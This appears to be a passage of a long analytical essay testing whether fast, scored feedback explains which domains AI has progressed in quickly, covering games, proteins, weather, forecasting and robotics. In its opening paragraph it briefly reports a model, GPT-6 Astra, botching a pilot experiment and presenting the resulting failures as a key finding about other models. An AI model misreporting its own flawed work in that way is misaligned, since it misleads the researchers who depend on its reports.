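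The lack of a score may explain the weak experiments, because in real work someone first has to decide what to measure. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the other models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that only checked whether the experiment had finished would have missed the mistake. The newer models in Hong's later test also fell short of Epoch's standard. However, Epoch has handed over one simple charting task to AI. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

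A direct test would compare researchers' and models' rankings of the same proposals with the results of carrying out all of them. Jaffe and Sherburn did part of this by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of the experiments and the results of earlier ones. The models' predictions were about halfway in accuracy between simply guessing that the score would stay the same and the best prediction that random variation allows. So models can judge some experiments in advance, though the study didn't compare the models' predictions with people's.

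It is also unclear how much models have practised choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training this skill directly, and that it may have improved as a by-product of general progress. If so, the skill has improved quickly without its own feedback loop, and defenders of the feedback explanation would have to show which other practice it came from.

### Pretraining loss as a target

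AI companies do have one research target with a precise number. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, when it learns to predict text. Researchers can measure its success on held-out text, which they have kept out of the training data:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position *i*, *p* is the probability the model gave it, N is the number of tokens, and L is the loss, or log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1.

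*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a model's loss is central to understanding AI progress, and gives OpenAI's measurements of it. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

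In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and between five and six months at the newer one.

Loss has most of the qualities of a good score. It takes little compute to calculate, varies by degree, and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But researchers had the same kind of score between 2022 and 2025, when progress was seven times slower, so a good score can't explain the acceleration by itself. Researchers also need a trained model before they can measure its loss. They can test an idea on a small model within hours, but they may not know whether it also works on the largest models until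 partway through a run that takes weeks. A method that works only at small scale is a bit like a robot policy that works only in a simulator.

Loss also doesn't measure everything that makes a model useful. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering. The post also warns that the way text is divided into tokens can change the score. It mentions Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement error. The blogger doubts this but considers it possible because the held-out sample is small.

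### Automated laboratories

Biologists and chemists can't get numerical answers to most of their questions as quickly. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists, run by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may have included too many frequent AI users. But one would expect a backlog if AI speeds up thinking of hypotheses more than testing them.

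Automated laboratories use robots to prepare samples, run tests and record the results, so experiments can continue overnight. They help most when people cause the delay. Suppose a test on cells takes two days because the cells have to grow, and technicians start two rounds a week. Robots working every day could start 3.5 rounds a week, with ten times as many samples in each. They would produce 17.5 times as many results, but researchers would have only 75% more rounds in which to learn from earlier results.

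James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still run only a fairly limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and the laboratories can be too expensive for many researchers. AI models could replace some experiments with predictions, but larger and more complex experiments need more complex models, and data to train those models is scarce.

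*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. Faster reading and writing will do little to shorten a project when most of the time is spent waiting for experiments. If a year-long project includes nine months of laboratory work, making everything else ten times faster shortens it to 9.3 months. Halving the laboratory time as well would shorten it to 4.8 months.

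## Domains that do not fit the explanation

Slow experiments delay research much as the explanation predicts, but other domains look like exceptions. Some games remained too hard for AI for years, although a computer could run and score them immediately. AI progressed quickly in protein science, weather prediction and the forecasting of world events, although each new answer takes days, months or years to arrive. These cases can help determine whether fast feedback is sufficient for progress and whether it is necessary.

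### Go before 2016

Computers could always follow the rules of Go exactly and count the score at the end. Yet in 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best programs a head start of 29 stones and still won. No program beat a professional on equal terms until AlphaGo defeated Fan Hui in October 2015.

Go programs mainly lacked a good way to search. Chess programs of the 1990s looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula based largely on counting pieces. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 250, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Nobody had a good formula for scoring Go positions either. In 2006 Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judged a move by playing many partly random games from it and counting the wins. Programs soon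 reached strong amateur level, and AlphaGo then added neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions.

Self-play was in use long before AlphaZero. In the early 1990s, IBM's TD-Gammon used it to play backgammon nearly as well as the best humans. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski (1994), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, trained a network with fewer than 500 adjustable numbers on 3,000 games on a small board. The network beat a commercial program set to a low level. AlphaZero later played that many full-size games about every 18 seconds.

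A defender of the explanation can therefore say, with some justification, that the computers of the 1990s were too slow to give Go programs fast feedback in practice, but methods mattered too. David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, which overtook an earlier superhuman program with about a fiftieth of the computing. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones, and 华侨网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that few had expected him to win even with that advantage.

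### Montezuma's Revenge

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) applied the same RL method to 49 Atari games. The method reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in more than half of them, but it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the tester scored 4,367.

The simulator ran as fast as it did for the other games. But the player earns no points until the character has climbed down ladders, jumped over a skull and reached a key, and most mistakes along the way are fatal. If reaching the key takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a player choosing at random would need about a trillion attempts, or 35 years at 1,000 attempts per second.

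Better exploration ended the stall. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the system a bonus for seeing something new:

bonus(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

Here *f* is a network with fixed random parameters, and f̂ learns to predict the output of *f*. The prediction is poor for an unfamiliar screen *s* and improves each time the screen appears, so the bonus fades and the system moves on to other rooms. This method beat the average human score. Go-Explore, published in 2019, kept a list of places it had reached, returned to promising ones and explored from there. It averaged over 43,000 points.

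The game lacked one condition for fast feedback, a score that shows degrees of success. Its designers never added one, but the researchers built a substitute into the training method. Whether a domain has useful feedback therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

### Hidden cards and hidden pieces

Contract bridge is a card game for two partnerships, who bid for the right to name a target and then try to reach it. A computer can deal and score a hand in a fraction of a second. But during the bidding, each player sees only 13 of the 52 cards, and the other 39 could be split among the other three players in about 84 quadrillion ways. This makes it much harder for a program to look ahead, because it doesn't know the current position. Players also use bids to give their partners information, and a program that practises only with copies of itself may develop a code that no other partner understands.

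In the best-known result against expert bridge players, in 2022, NooK, from the French company NukkAI, did better than eight champions in 67 of 80 sets of deals, but the match left out bidding. More recent work still tends to test programs against other programs. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) added a look-ahead search to a bridge program, which then beat the version without search 60.1% of the time. With eight times as much search it won 72.5% of the time, but with sixteen times as much it won only 66.5%. In one of the five runs, the program learned to bid for grand slams, which require winning every trick, without the cards to make them. It lost heavily to WBridge5, a former computer champion. It is still not known whether any program matches the best human pairs at the full game.

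Stratego is a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. DeepMind's DeepNash learned it by self-play in 2022 and reached expert level, but no program could yet beat the best player. In 2026 Ataraxos, built at four American universities, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15–1 with four draws. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) attributes this mainly to a second neural network that estimates what the hidden pieces are, so that the program can search likely positions.

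Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself. DeepNash had played 34 times as many, about 5.5 billion according to press accounts at the time. Actu Alt Plus' *Stratego, l’IA Ataraxos bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (2026) reports that the computing for Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. A better way of handling hidden information evidently helped more than billions of additional games. Self-play has also worked in Generals.io, an online strategy game where players see only part of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that came first in all ten weekly rankings during its deployment.

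### NetHack

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is the hardest of these games for the explanation to account for. It runs as plain text at thousands of moves per second, and public servers have recorded well over a million human games, so both simulated and human data are plentiful. Winning means descending through more than 50 levels, which often takes tens of thousands of actions, and death ends the game for good. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) reports that 0.96% of games on one public server in January 2024 ended in a win, which players call an ascension, though that figure includes beginners.

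For years, hand-written programs did better at NetHack than systems that learned. BotHack was the first to win, but *LuckyMera* (2023) notes that it relied mostly on a flaw that the developers have since removed. In a 2021 competition, hand-written bots had three times the median score of bots trained with deep RL, but even the best bots were far from winning a typical game, according to *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022). The leading bot, AutoAscend, switched between separate routines for fighting, eating and exploring, as *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023) explains.

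Rare rewards were one obstacle, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Another was credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions caused a success or failure. For example, a character may starve on the tenth level because it left food behind on the third. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies credit assignment as a central difficulty.

Language models were also weak at first. In BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, a game's score is the percentage of human games reaching the same point that end in a win. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 1.57%. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a complete, searchable log of everything they had done and let them play five games in a row. With GPT-5.6, the best score in each set of five games averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log.

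On 21 September 2026 GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) believes this was the first win by a language model. The model wrote its own software to play the game and could consult the game's source code. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes further wins at the software-testing company Antithesis. A few wins don't show that AI matches expert players, who win far more often than the public average. But NetHack's speed and scoring had not changed since 2021, so they can't explain the improvement. More capable general models, better tools and better memory are more likely causes.

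A system can practice a task repeatedly and still not learn from it. Epoch AI had language models play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times and encouraged them to take notes. Despite their notes and a score after every game, the models showed no improvement and stayed far below an expert's 20 points out of 21.

### How fast a simulator has to be

Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's racing program, shows that practice doesn't have to run faster than real time. It learned on PlayStation 4 consoles, which run the game only in real time. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) reports that Sophy outperformed about 95% of human drivers within a day or two. It then trained for more than a week, about 45,000 hours of driving in total, before its lap times stopped improving.

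Sophy could make do with this because it got feedback ten times a second. Its reward included the distance it had covered along the track, so it didn't have to finish a lap to learn whether a turn had gone well. It also stored its experience and trained on the same moments repeatedly. Its task was to race in the simulator itself, so there was no sim-to-real gap.

In July 2021 a team of four Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. In October it won by 104 to 52. By then the researchers had enlarged the network, adjusted the rewards and varied the opponents, but the consoles were no faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites Sophy among the systems that discovered strategies people hadn't expected.

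Two hundred robots working around the clock would collect 45,000 hours of experience in just over nine days and, at $20,000 per station, would cost $4 million. Real-time speed therefore doesn't explain why robots remain below human skill. The racing game has other advantages, such as automatically returning crashed cars to the track and using the same tracks every time.

### Proteins

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from some of the most expensive labels in science. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, and finding that structure in a laboratory can take months or years. Scientists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank since 1971, and it held about 170,000 structures when AlphaFold succeeded. The archive's American operators estimate that replacing one structure would cost about $100,000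 on average. At that rate, replacing the whole collection would cost about $17 billion.

DeepMind didn't have to pay for the experiments that determined the protein structures in AlphaFold's training data, or wait for new ones. During training, AlphaFold predicted a known structure from the protein's amino acid sequence, and a program compared the prediction with the structure found by experiment. The experiment may have taken a year, but the comparison was almost immediate. Developers can therefore get fast feedback from a stock of solved examples, even when solving a new one takes years.

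The archive of protein structures wasn't enough by itself. It held 100,000 structures in 2014, but predictions for proteins unlike any in the archive were still poor. In a blind test held every two years, DeepMind's median score on the hardest proteins rose from about 60 out of 100 in 2018 to 87 in 2020, while the archive grew by less than a fifth. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a largely new network design. They also used AlphaFold to predict about 350,000 more structures and trained it on the parts predicted with high confidence, which extended the supply of training data a little.

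### Weather and language

A ten-day weather forecast takes ten days to check, but a model can learn from past weather. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepMind's GraphCast, which was trained on 39 years of weather data. The data came from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather across the whole Earth that forecasters make by feeding old observations into a physics model. GraphCast learned to predict the weather six hours ahead, so 39 years gave it about 57,000 steps to learn from. It beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. In 2025, the European forecasting centre that runs that system began running its own AI model alongside it.

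The reanalysis relied on decades of work on physical simulation, so its data are partly the product of a good simulator. The data are also unusually rich, because each snapshot contains more than 200 million numbers.

Translation and conversation had even more data. In the late 1980s IBM researchers trained a translation program on the Canadian parliament's records, which exist in English and French. Chatbots learned mostly from text that people had written for other purposes. Models became fluent by imitating people, even though no program could reliably score a translation or a friendly reply. But the parliamentary records were available long before machine translation became good, so here too the data was not enough without better methods and faster computers.

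### Forecasting

Questions about elections, wars or interest rates take weeks or months to resolve, and one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose that events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another says 60%. If they are scored by the squared error of their probabilities, a standard rule, the better forecaster needs over 300 questions to build a lead about twice its usual random error. The forecasting platform Metaculus scored 297 questions in its Spring 2026 tournament, and these resolved over five months.

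AI progressed quickly at forecasting anyway. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest between people and machines, AFP reported. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer. The last difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals still held the top four individual places.

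A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters. He has changed his mind, though he has also since worked with a company that makes AI forecasters. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disagrees in *Not So Fast*. It says that models haven't equalled its forecasters in client work, but concedes that its sample is small. It also points out that the Metaculus questions are all short-term.

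Most AI forecasters combine a general language model with software for researching the question, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Much of their improvement may therefore come from better general models. Developers can also use old questions. If a model's training text ends in January, they can ask it about March events with known outcomes and score thousands of predictions at once. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model this way in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* and matched the accuracy of much larger ones. Developers have to keep later news out of the model's searches, or it will practise looking up answers instead of predicting them.

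Conditional questions, such as what would have happened if a different party had won an election, could test whether the stock of past outcomes made AI good at forecasting. Few archives contain old questions of this kind, because nobody ever finds out the answers, so AI should do worse on them if this explanation is right. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists answering such questions among the abilities that researchers still need to test.

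### Whether a stock of data saves the explanation

The explanation covers proteins, weather and language well if it includes existing stocks of data. But its defenders still have to say in advance which data count, or no result could contradict it. For example, they have to say whether the NetHack guides that GPT-6 Astra was presumably trained on count as data for playing NetHack, and whether the history that AI forecasters were trained on counts as data for forecasting.

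One possible rule is to count only records that pair the situation a system will face with a correct answer or a good action. Protein structures, reanalysed weather, translated speeches and resolved forecasting questions qualify, but a general history book doesn't. NetHack guides are borderline because they describe good play without showing what to do on a particular turn.

Progress in Go and NetHack does not fit the explanation. Go had large collections of expert games for years before AlphaGo, and NetHack also had recorded games. Both games could also be played to generate more data, yet progress stalled.

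### The claim that survives

Fast feedback is neither sufficient nor necessary for quick progress. Go, Montezuma's Revenge, Stratego and NetHack all provided it, but they also required better search, exploration, memory or handling of hidden information. Protein and weather prediction progressed quickly without it because developers could learn from existing answers. These cases leave only the narrower claim that progress should be slow in a domain that has neither a collection of relevant examples nor a steady supply of scored attempts.

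| | Large stock | Small stock |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast flow** | Go, programming, NetHack | Montezuma's Revenge, Gran Turismo |
| **Slow flow** | Proteins, weather, translation | Very rare diseases, long-term effects of new diets |

The revised claim supports a firm prediction only for the bottom right of the table. Progress is possible elsewhere, but the claim doesn't imply when it will come.

The explanation also needs a threshold for a "large" dataset. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures, GraphCast on 57,000 time steps and Google's eye-disease model on 128,175 photographs, so 50,000 good examples might serve as a rough threshold. A disease with 8,000 patients worldwide falls well short. Robot handling is harder to classify because Open X-Embodiment's recordings far exceed the threshold in total, but few show any one household chore. The explanation predicts fast progress there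 only if recordings of other chores and dissimilar robots count towards the threshold.

GPT-6 Astra's skill with robot arms may be a counterexample if OpenAI did not train the model on robot recordings. Choosing research experiments may be another, since models have improved at it quickly without any known training on the task. OpenAI and Anthropic could largely settle both cases by publishing what their models were trained on.

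## Rival explanations and how to test them

Robots get slow feedback when they handle household objects, but the task also requires good perception, dexterous hands and very few mistakes. Any of these could explain why robots still do it badly. To show that slow feedback is the cause, researchers need cases where the rival explanations predict a different result.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers like an adult but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On his account, perception and movement feel easy to people only because evolution has refined them for so long.

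Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a more careful version of this argument. Erdil estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁵ calculations by the age of 30. Leading AI systems used at least as much computing and far more data, yet people were better at many tasks, so the brain must have better ways of learning. Erdil expects these ways of learning to work best for skills that are both ancient and important for survival, which would make those skills the hardest for AI to match.

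In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would automate mathematical reasoning and software engineering before car repair, plumbing and surgery. His prediction has held up well so far, but the feedback explanation predicts much the same order.

The two explanations make different predictions about walking. Animals walked long before any of them used tools, so if older skills are harder to copy, walking should have been harder for robots than hammering. Robots learned to walk first, as expected if ease of simulation matters more. Two-legged walking evolved fairly recently, but four-legged robots also walked before robot hands could use tools.

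Vision is also a problem for Moravec's explanation. In the AI as Normal Technology essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that people cited vision as an example of the paradox until AI suddenly became much better at recognising objects around 2012.

Narayanan also argues that nobody has properly tested the paradox. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 easy for both people and AI, 25 hard for both, 25 easy only for people and 25 easy only for AI. Across all 100, difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for AI. But researchers find the first two groups uninteresting, because they include tasks like tic-tac-toe, which is easy to program, and predicting stock prices, which nobody can do well. In the remaining 50 tasks, the ones that are easy for people are hard for AI, and vice versa.

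Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. People don't write down how to move an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. On this view, evolution is one reason the data is missing, so the paradox partly explains slow feedback rather than competing with it as an explanation of slow progress.

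The company tested its robot model on everyday tasks proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as using a key and turning a sock inside out. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new recordings, and the model succeeded 52% of the time on average. A standard model trained on images and text, but not on earlier robot data, completed none of the tasks after similar preparation. This suggests that the company's model succeeded because it had already trained on recordings of other robot tasks, although the two models may also have differed in design.

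### Hardware and touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes how slowly robot hands have changed. A computer-controlled hand at MIT was stacking blocks by 1961. The two-fingered gripper dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work.

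Brooks also thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. Human dexterity depends on dense touch sensors in the fingertips, and Robotics & Automation News (2025) quotes him as saying that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data". The University of Oxford's *The science of human touch* similarly argues that robots can't reach human-level competence in the physical world if they rarely experience it through touch.

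Holson expected some of his tasks to require force sensing too. But in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says that Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of his 15 tasks within months without force sensors. A wrist camera can record a rubber fingertip bending or a knife pressing into bread, and the policy can estimate the force from those images. Holson warns that the same policy might fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

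Hardware did block two of the hardest tasks. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool.

Teleoperation can help separate hardware problems from learning problems. If a person can complete a task by controlling the robot remotely, the hardware is good enough for that task, and any remaining failures come from the policy. Physical Intelligence trained its policy for the sock task on demonstrations from people controlling the same kind of gripper, so the hardware didn't make that task impossible. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to publish the operators' failures and times, because training sets often leave out bad attempts.

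Better hardware can also speed up feedback. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* credits much of the recent progress in robotics to two projects, ALOHA and UMI, that made demonstrations easier to record. A mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. When cheap arms and more recordings arrive together, it is hard to tell which caused the progress.

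### Very high reliability

A domain might appear to stall because people demand far fewer mistakes there than elsewhere. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, was testing on public roads in 2009, but Holson says he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Unlike bad code, which a programmer can throw away, a collision can't be undone.

How skilled a model looks can depend a lot on the reliability required. In METR's time-horizon measurements, the odds of failure typically rise about 1.8-fold each time the task length doubles. GPT-5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5 would have a 99% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 40 seconds. This is a rough extrapolation, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, and measuring them would require many more very short tasks. If programmers had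 insisted on 99% success at the first attempt, programming might have looked like a stalled domain too.

But high standards explain slow adoption better than they explain low skill, because a robot that fails at half its chores is worse than a person by any standard.

Reliability is also partly a feedback problem. As a system improves, its failures become rarer, so researchers have fewer of them to learn from and testing takes longer. To show with 95% confidence that a robot drops fewer than one glass in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 attempts without a drop. This would take XDOF's six workstations just over six days. Showing that it drops fewer than one in 100,000 would take about 20 months.

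### Missing algorithms

Developers may lack the right learning method for some domains. AI got better at Go and Montezuma's Revenge when researchers found better methods, although the games hadn't changed. Erdil's comparison with the brain also supports this explanation. A person who has seen someone turn a sock inside out can learn to do it in a few tries, whereas Physical Intelligence's policy needed about eight hours of recordings.

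However, a shortage of data and a missing algorithm can be the same problem. Suppose a method needs 10,000 hours of recordings to reach human skill and developers have 1,000. They could reach that skill either by collecting ten times as much data or by finding a method that needs a tenth as much.

Researchers can test whether scarce data or inadequate methods slowed progress by holding the data fixed and changing the method. AlphaFold came close to this test, because its accuracy improved far more than its supply of protein structures grew. Researchers can also run an old method on a newer, larger dataset. If the method still fails with a hundred times as many examples, scarce data was not the only obstacle.

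The missing-algorithm explanation fits every stall. Unless its defenders say beforehand which domains lack a good algorithm and why, they can point to whatever method eventually worked and conclude that it had been missing.

### Money and attention

Karpathy has revised his view that AI improves fastest at tasks it can practise and score automatically. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) attributes uneven progress to some combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" about it. For example, he thinks the main reason GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 was that OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data, though some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress.

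Karpathy's post includes a summary that a language model wrote at his request, with this rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The factors multiply, so a domain that scores near zero on one should improve little, however well it scores on the others. But none of the factors has a unit, and they overlap, because companies give more attention to valuable tasks and attention can make a task easier to verify. Karpathy says almost anything can be made verifiable to some extent, for example by having several language models judge a piece of writing.

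Lack of attention is a poor explanation for slow progress in household robots. Brooks counts more than 65 years of research on robot manipulation and says investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions, into training humanoids. Most of this money is recent, though, so it may not have had its full effect yet.

Attention may also be a result of fast feedback. Companies invest heavily in programming partly because they can see quickly whether the investment is working. A lab could test this by choosing a valuable, easily scored task that it has neglected and training a model on it. Rapid improvement would show that the task had been held back by a lack of attention. Spending the same amount on a task with slow feedback would show how much money can achieve without fast feedback.

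### The *Science Robotics* debate

In May 2025, six roboticists at a conference in Atlanta debated whether data will solve robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Robotics* that August, summarizes the debate. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes the positions.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for data. Rus said that physical models work in controlled settings but can't capture tasks like folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the training data grew to cover more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously programmed by hand.

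Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't", which is dangerous where safety matters. Billard said real-world data is scarce, simulation is limited and physical tasks vary endlessly. Park argued that known principles of force and motion can help researchers decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining models with data, and said robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could anticipate.

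The two sides disagreed more about the remedy than about the cause. Billard's case against relying on data starts from the same data shortage as the feedback explanation. Tedrake thought robotics would probably need both data and models.

Ken Goldberg, who moderated the debate, wants to use both. Conventional engineering would make robots useful enough to collect data while they work. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he explains that engineers can split a task into modules, such as locating a parcel, planning the arm's path and controlling the motors. They can then test each module separately and replace it when a learned one works better.

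The data the robots collect can also prepare them for related tasks. Ambi Robotics, for example, moved from sorting parcels to stacking them. People can step in when the robots get stuck. Ambi's robots drop a parcel a few times an hour, and Waymo's cars can ask remote operators for help in unfamiliar situations.

Goldberg expects purely learned systems to win eventually, and offers engineering as a way to get there sooner. If he is right, conventional engineering can end a stall caused by a lack of data. But Waymo and Ambi each chose a task with a fairly limited range of situations, and neither shows that the method will lead to a robot that can do any chore it is given.

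### Progress that nobody scores

AI may be improving at tasks such as writing and giving advice about as fast as at programming, without anyone being able to measure it. Wei observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade have quick, objective scores, and that it would be hard to popularize a benchmark without them. A list of benchmarks that AI has mastered will therefore contain mostly tasks whose results are easy to check.

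Unreliable scoring can also hide progress. Suppose a new model writes better essays than the old one 80% of the time, but judges pick the better essay only 65% of the time. They will prefer the new model's essay in 59% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35). In mathematics, if a program picks the better answer 99% of the time, the same improvement will show up as 79%. Researchers would need about 120 comparisons to distinguish the essay result from chance, and about a dozen for the mathematics result.

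Benchmark scores can also make progress look faster than it is. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. Researchers may also choose benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon.

Poor measurement is a strong rival explanation for apparently slow progress on essays but a weak one for household robots, because anyone can see whether a shirt is on its hanger. For essays, legal advice and similar work, researchers could keep the outputs of old models and have experts compare them blind with those of new models. With enough comparisons, researchers could tell slow progress from poor measurement.

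### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025 METR applied its time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's driver-assistance system. The figures cover models up to the first half of 2025.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | at a similar rate |
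| Driving with Tesla's system | not stated | doubled about every 20 months |

Self-driving was the only physical task for which METR described a trend, and it had the slowest growth. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months becomes 8 times longer, while one that doubles every 4 months becomes about 33,000 times longer. METR used a 50% success rate for both driving and software, so a stricter standard for driving can't explain the difference.

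The driving data comes from surveys and apps that record how far Tesla owners drive before the system disengages. Owners may use the system mainly on roads where they expect it to work. METR also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, so the trend may reflect Tesla's progress more than progress on physical tasks in general.

Computer use is an interesting case because it needs no robot and developers can easily reset the environment. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* gives a success rate of a little over 40% for the best systems on one computer-use benchmark, compared with about 73% for people, who took a median of 112 seconds. More than 75% of the failures that researchers examined on that benchmark involved inaccurate mouse clicks. This looks like Moravec's paradox, but models may also have had few recordings of precise clicking to learn from.

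METR has since updated its software measurements, but its main page still cites the 2025 comparison, with no new physical tasks. Scores on Playground's more recent robot benchmarks rose sharply in autumn 2026, but these benchmarks measure success rates, so they don't show whether robots' time horizons are growing as fast as those for software.

### Comparisons that hold other things fixed

Walking and handling objects are useful to compare because the same laboratories work on both, often with the same robots. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says simulated practice works quite well for running and acrobatics but doesn't seem to work for dexterity. Boston Dynamics' Atlas shows the same contrast, even though one company built its legs and hands.

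This comparison largely controls for money and researchers, but not for hardware, because a good hand is harder to build than a good leg. Handling objects also depends more on touch, leaves less room for error and makes it harder to design a good reward. A closer comparison would use one robot hand on hard and soft objects of the same size and weight, since simulators model hard objects better. After equal practice in simulation on both, researchers could check whether performance drops more on real soft objects than on real hard ones. Soft objects may also be harder to grip, but researchers could help correct for that by measuring how often people succeed with each kind when steering the same hand.

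Comparing mathematics before and after automatic checking is a weaker test. Lean first appeared in 2013, more than a decade before AI became good at research mathematics. Language models, computing and investment all grew enormously in between, so the timing is little evidence of how much Lean contributed. A better test would compare branches of mathematics at one moment, because Lean's library covers some far more fully than others. The model and the computing would then be the same, although the well-covered branches may also have more textbooks for the model to learn from. An AI lab could run a stronger test by training two copies of one model on the same problems and using Lean to score only one copy's answers.

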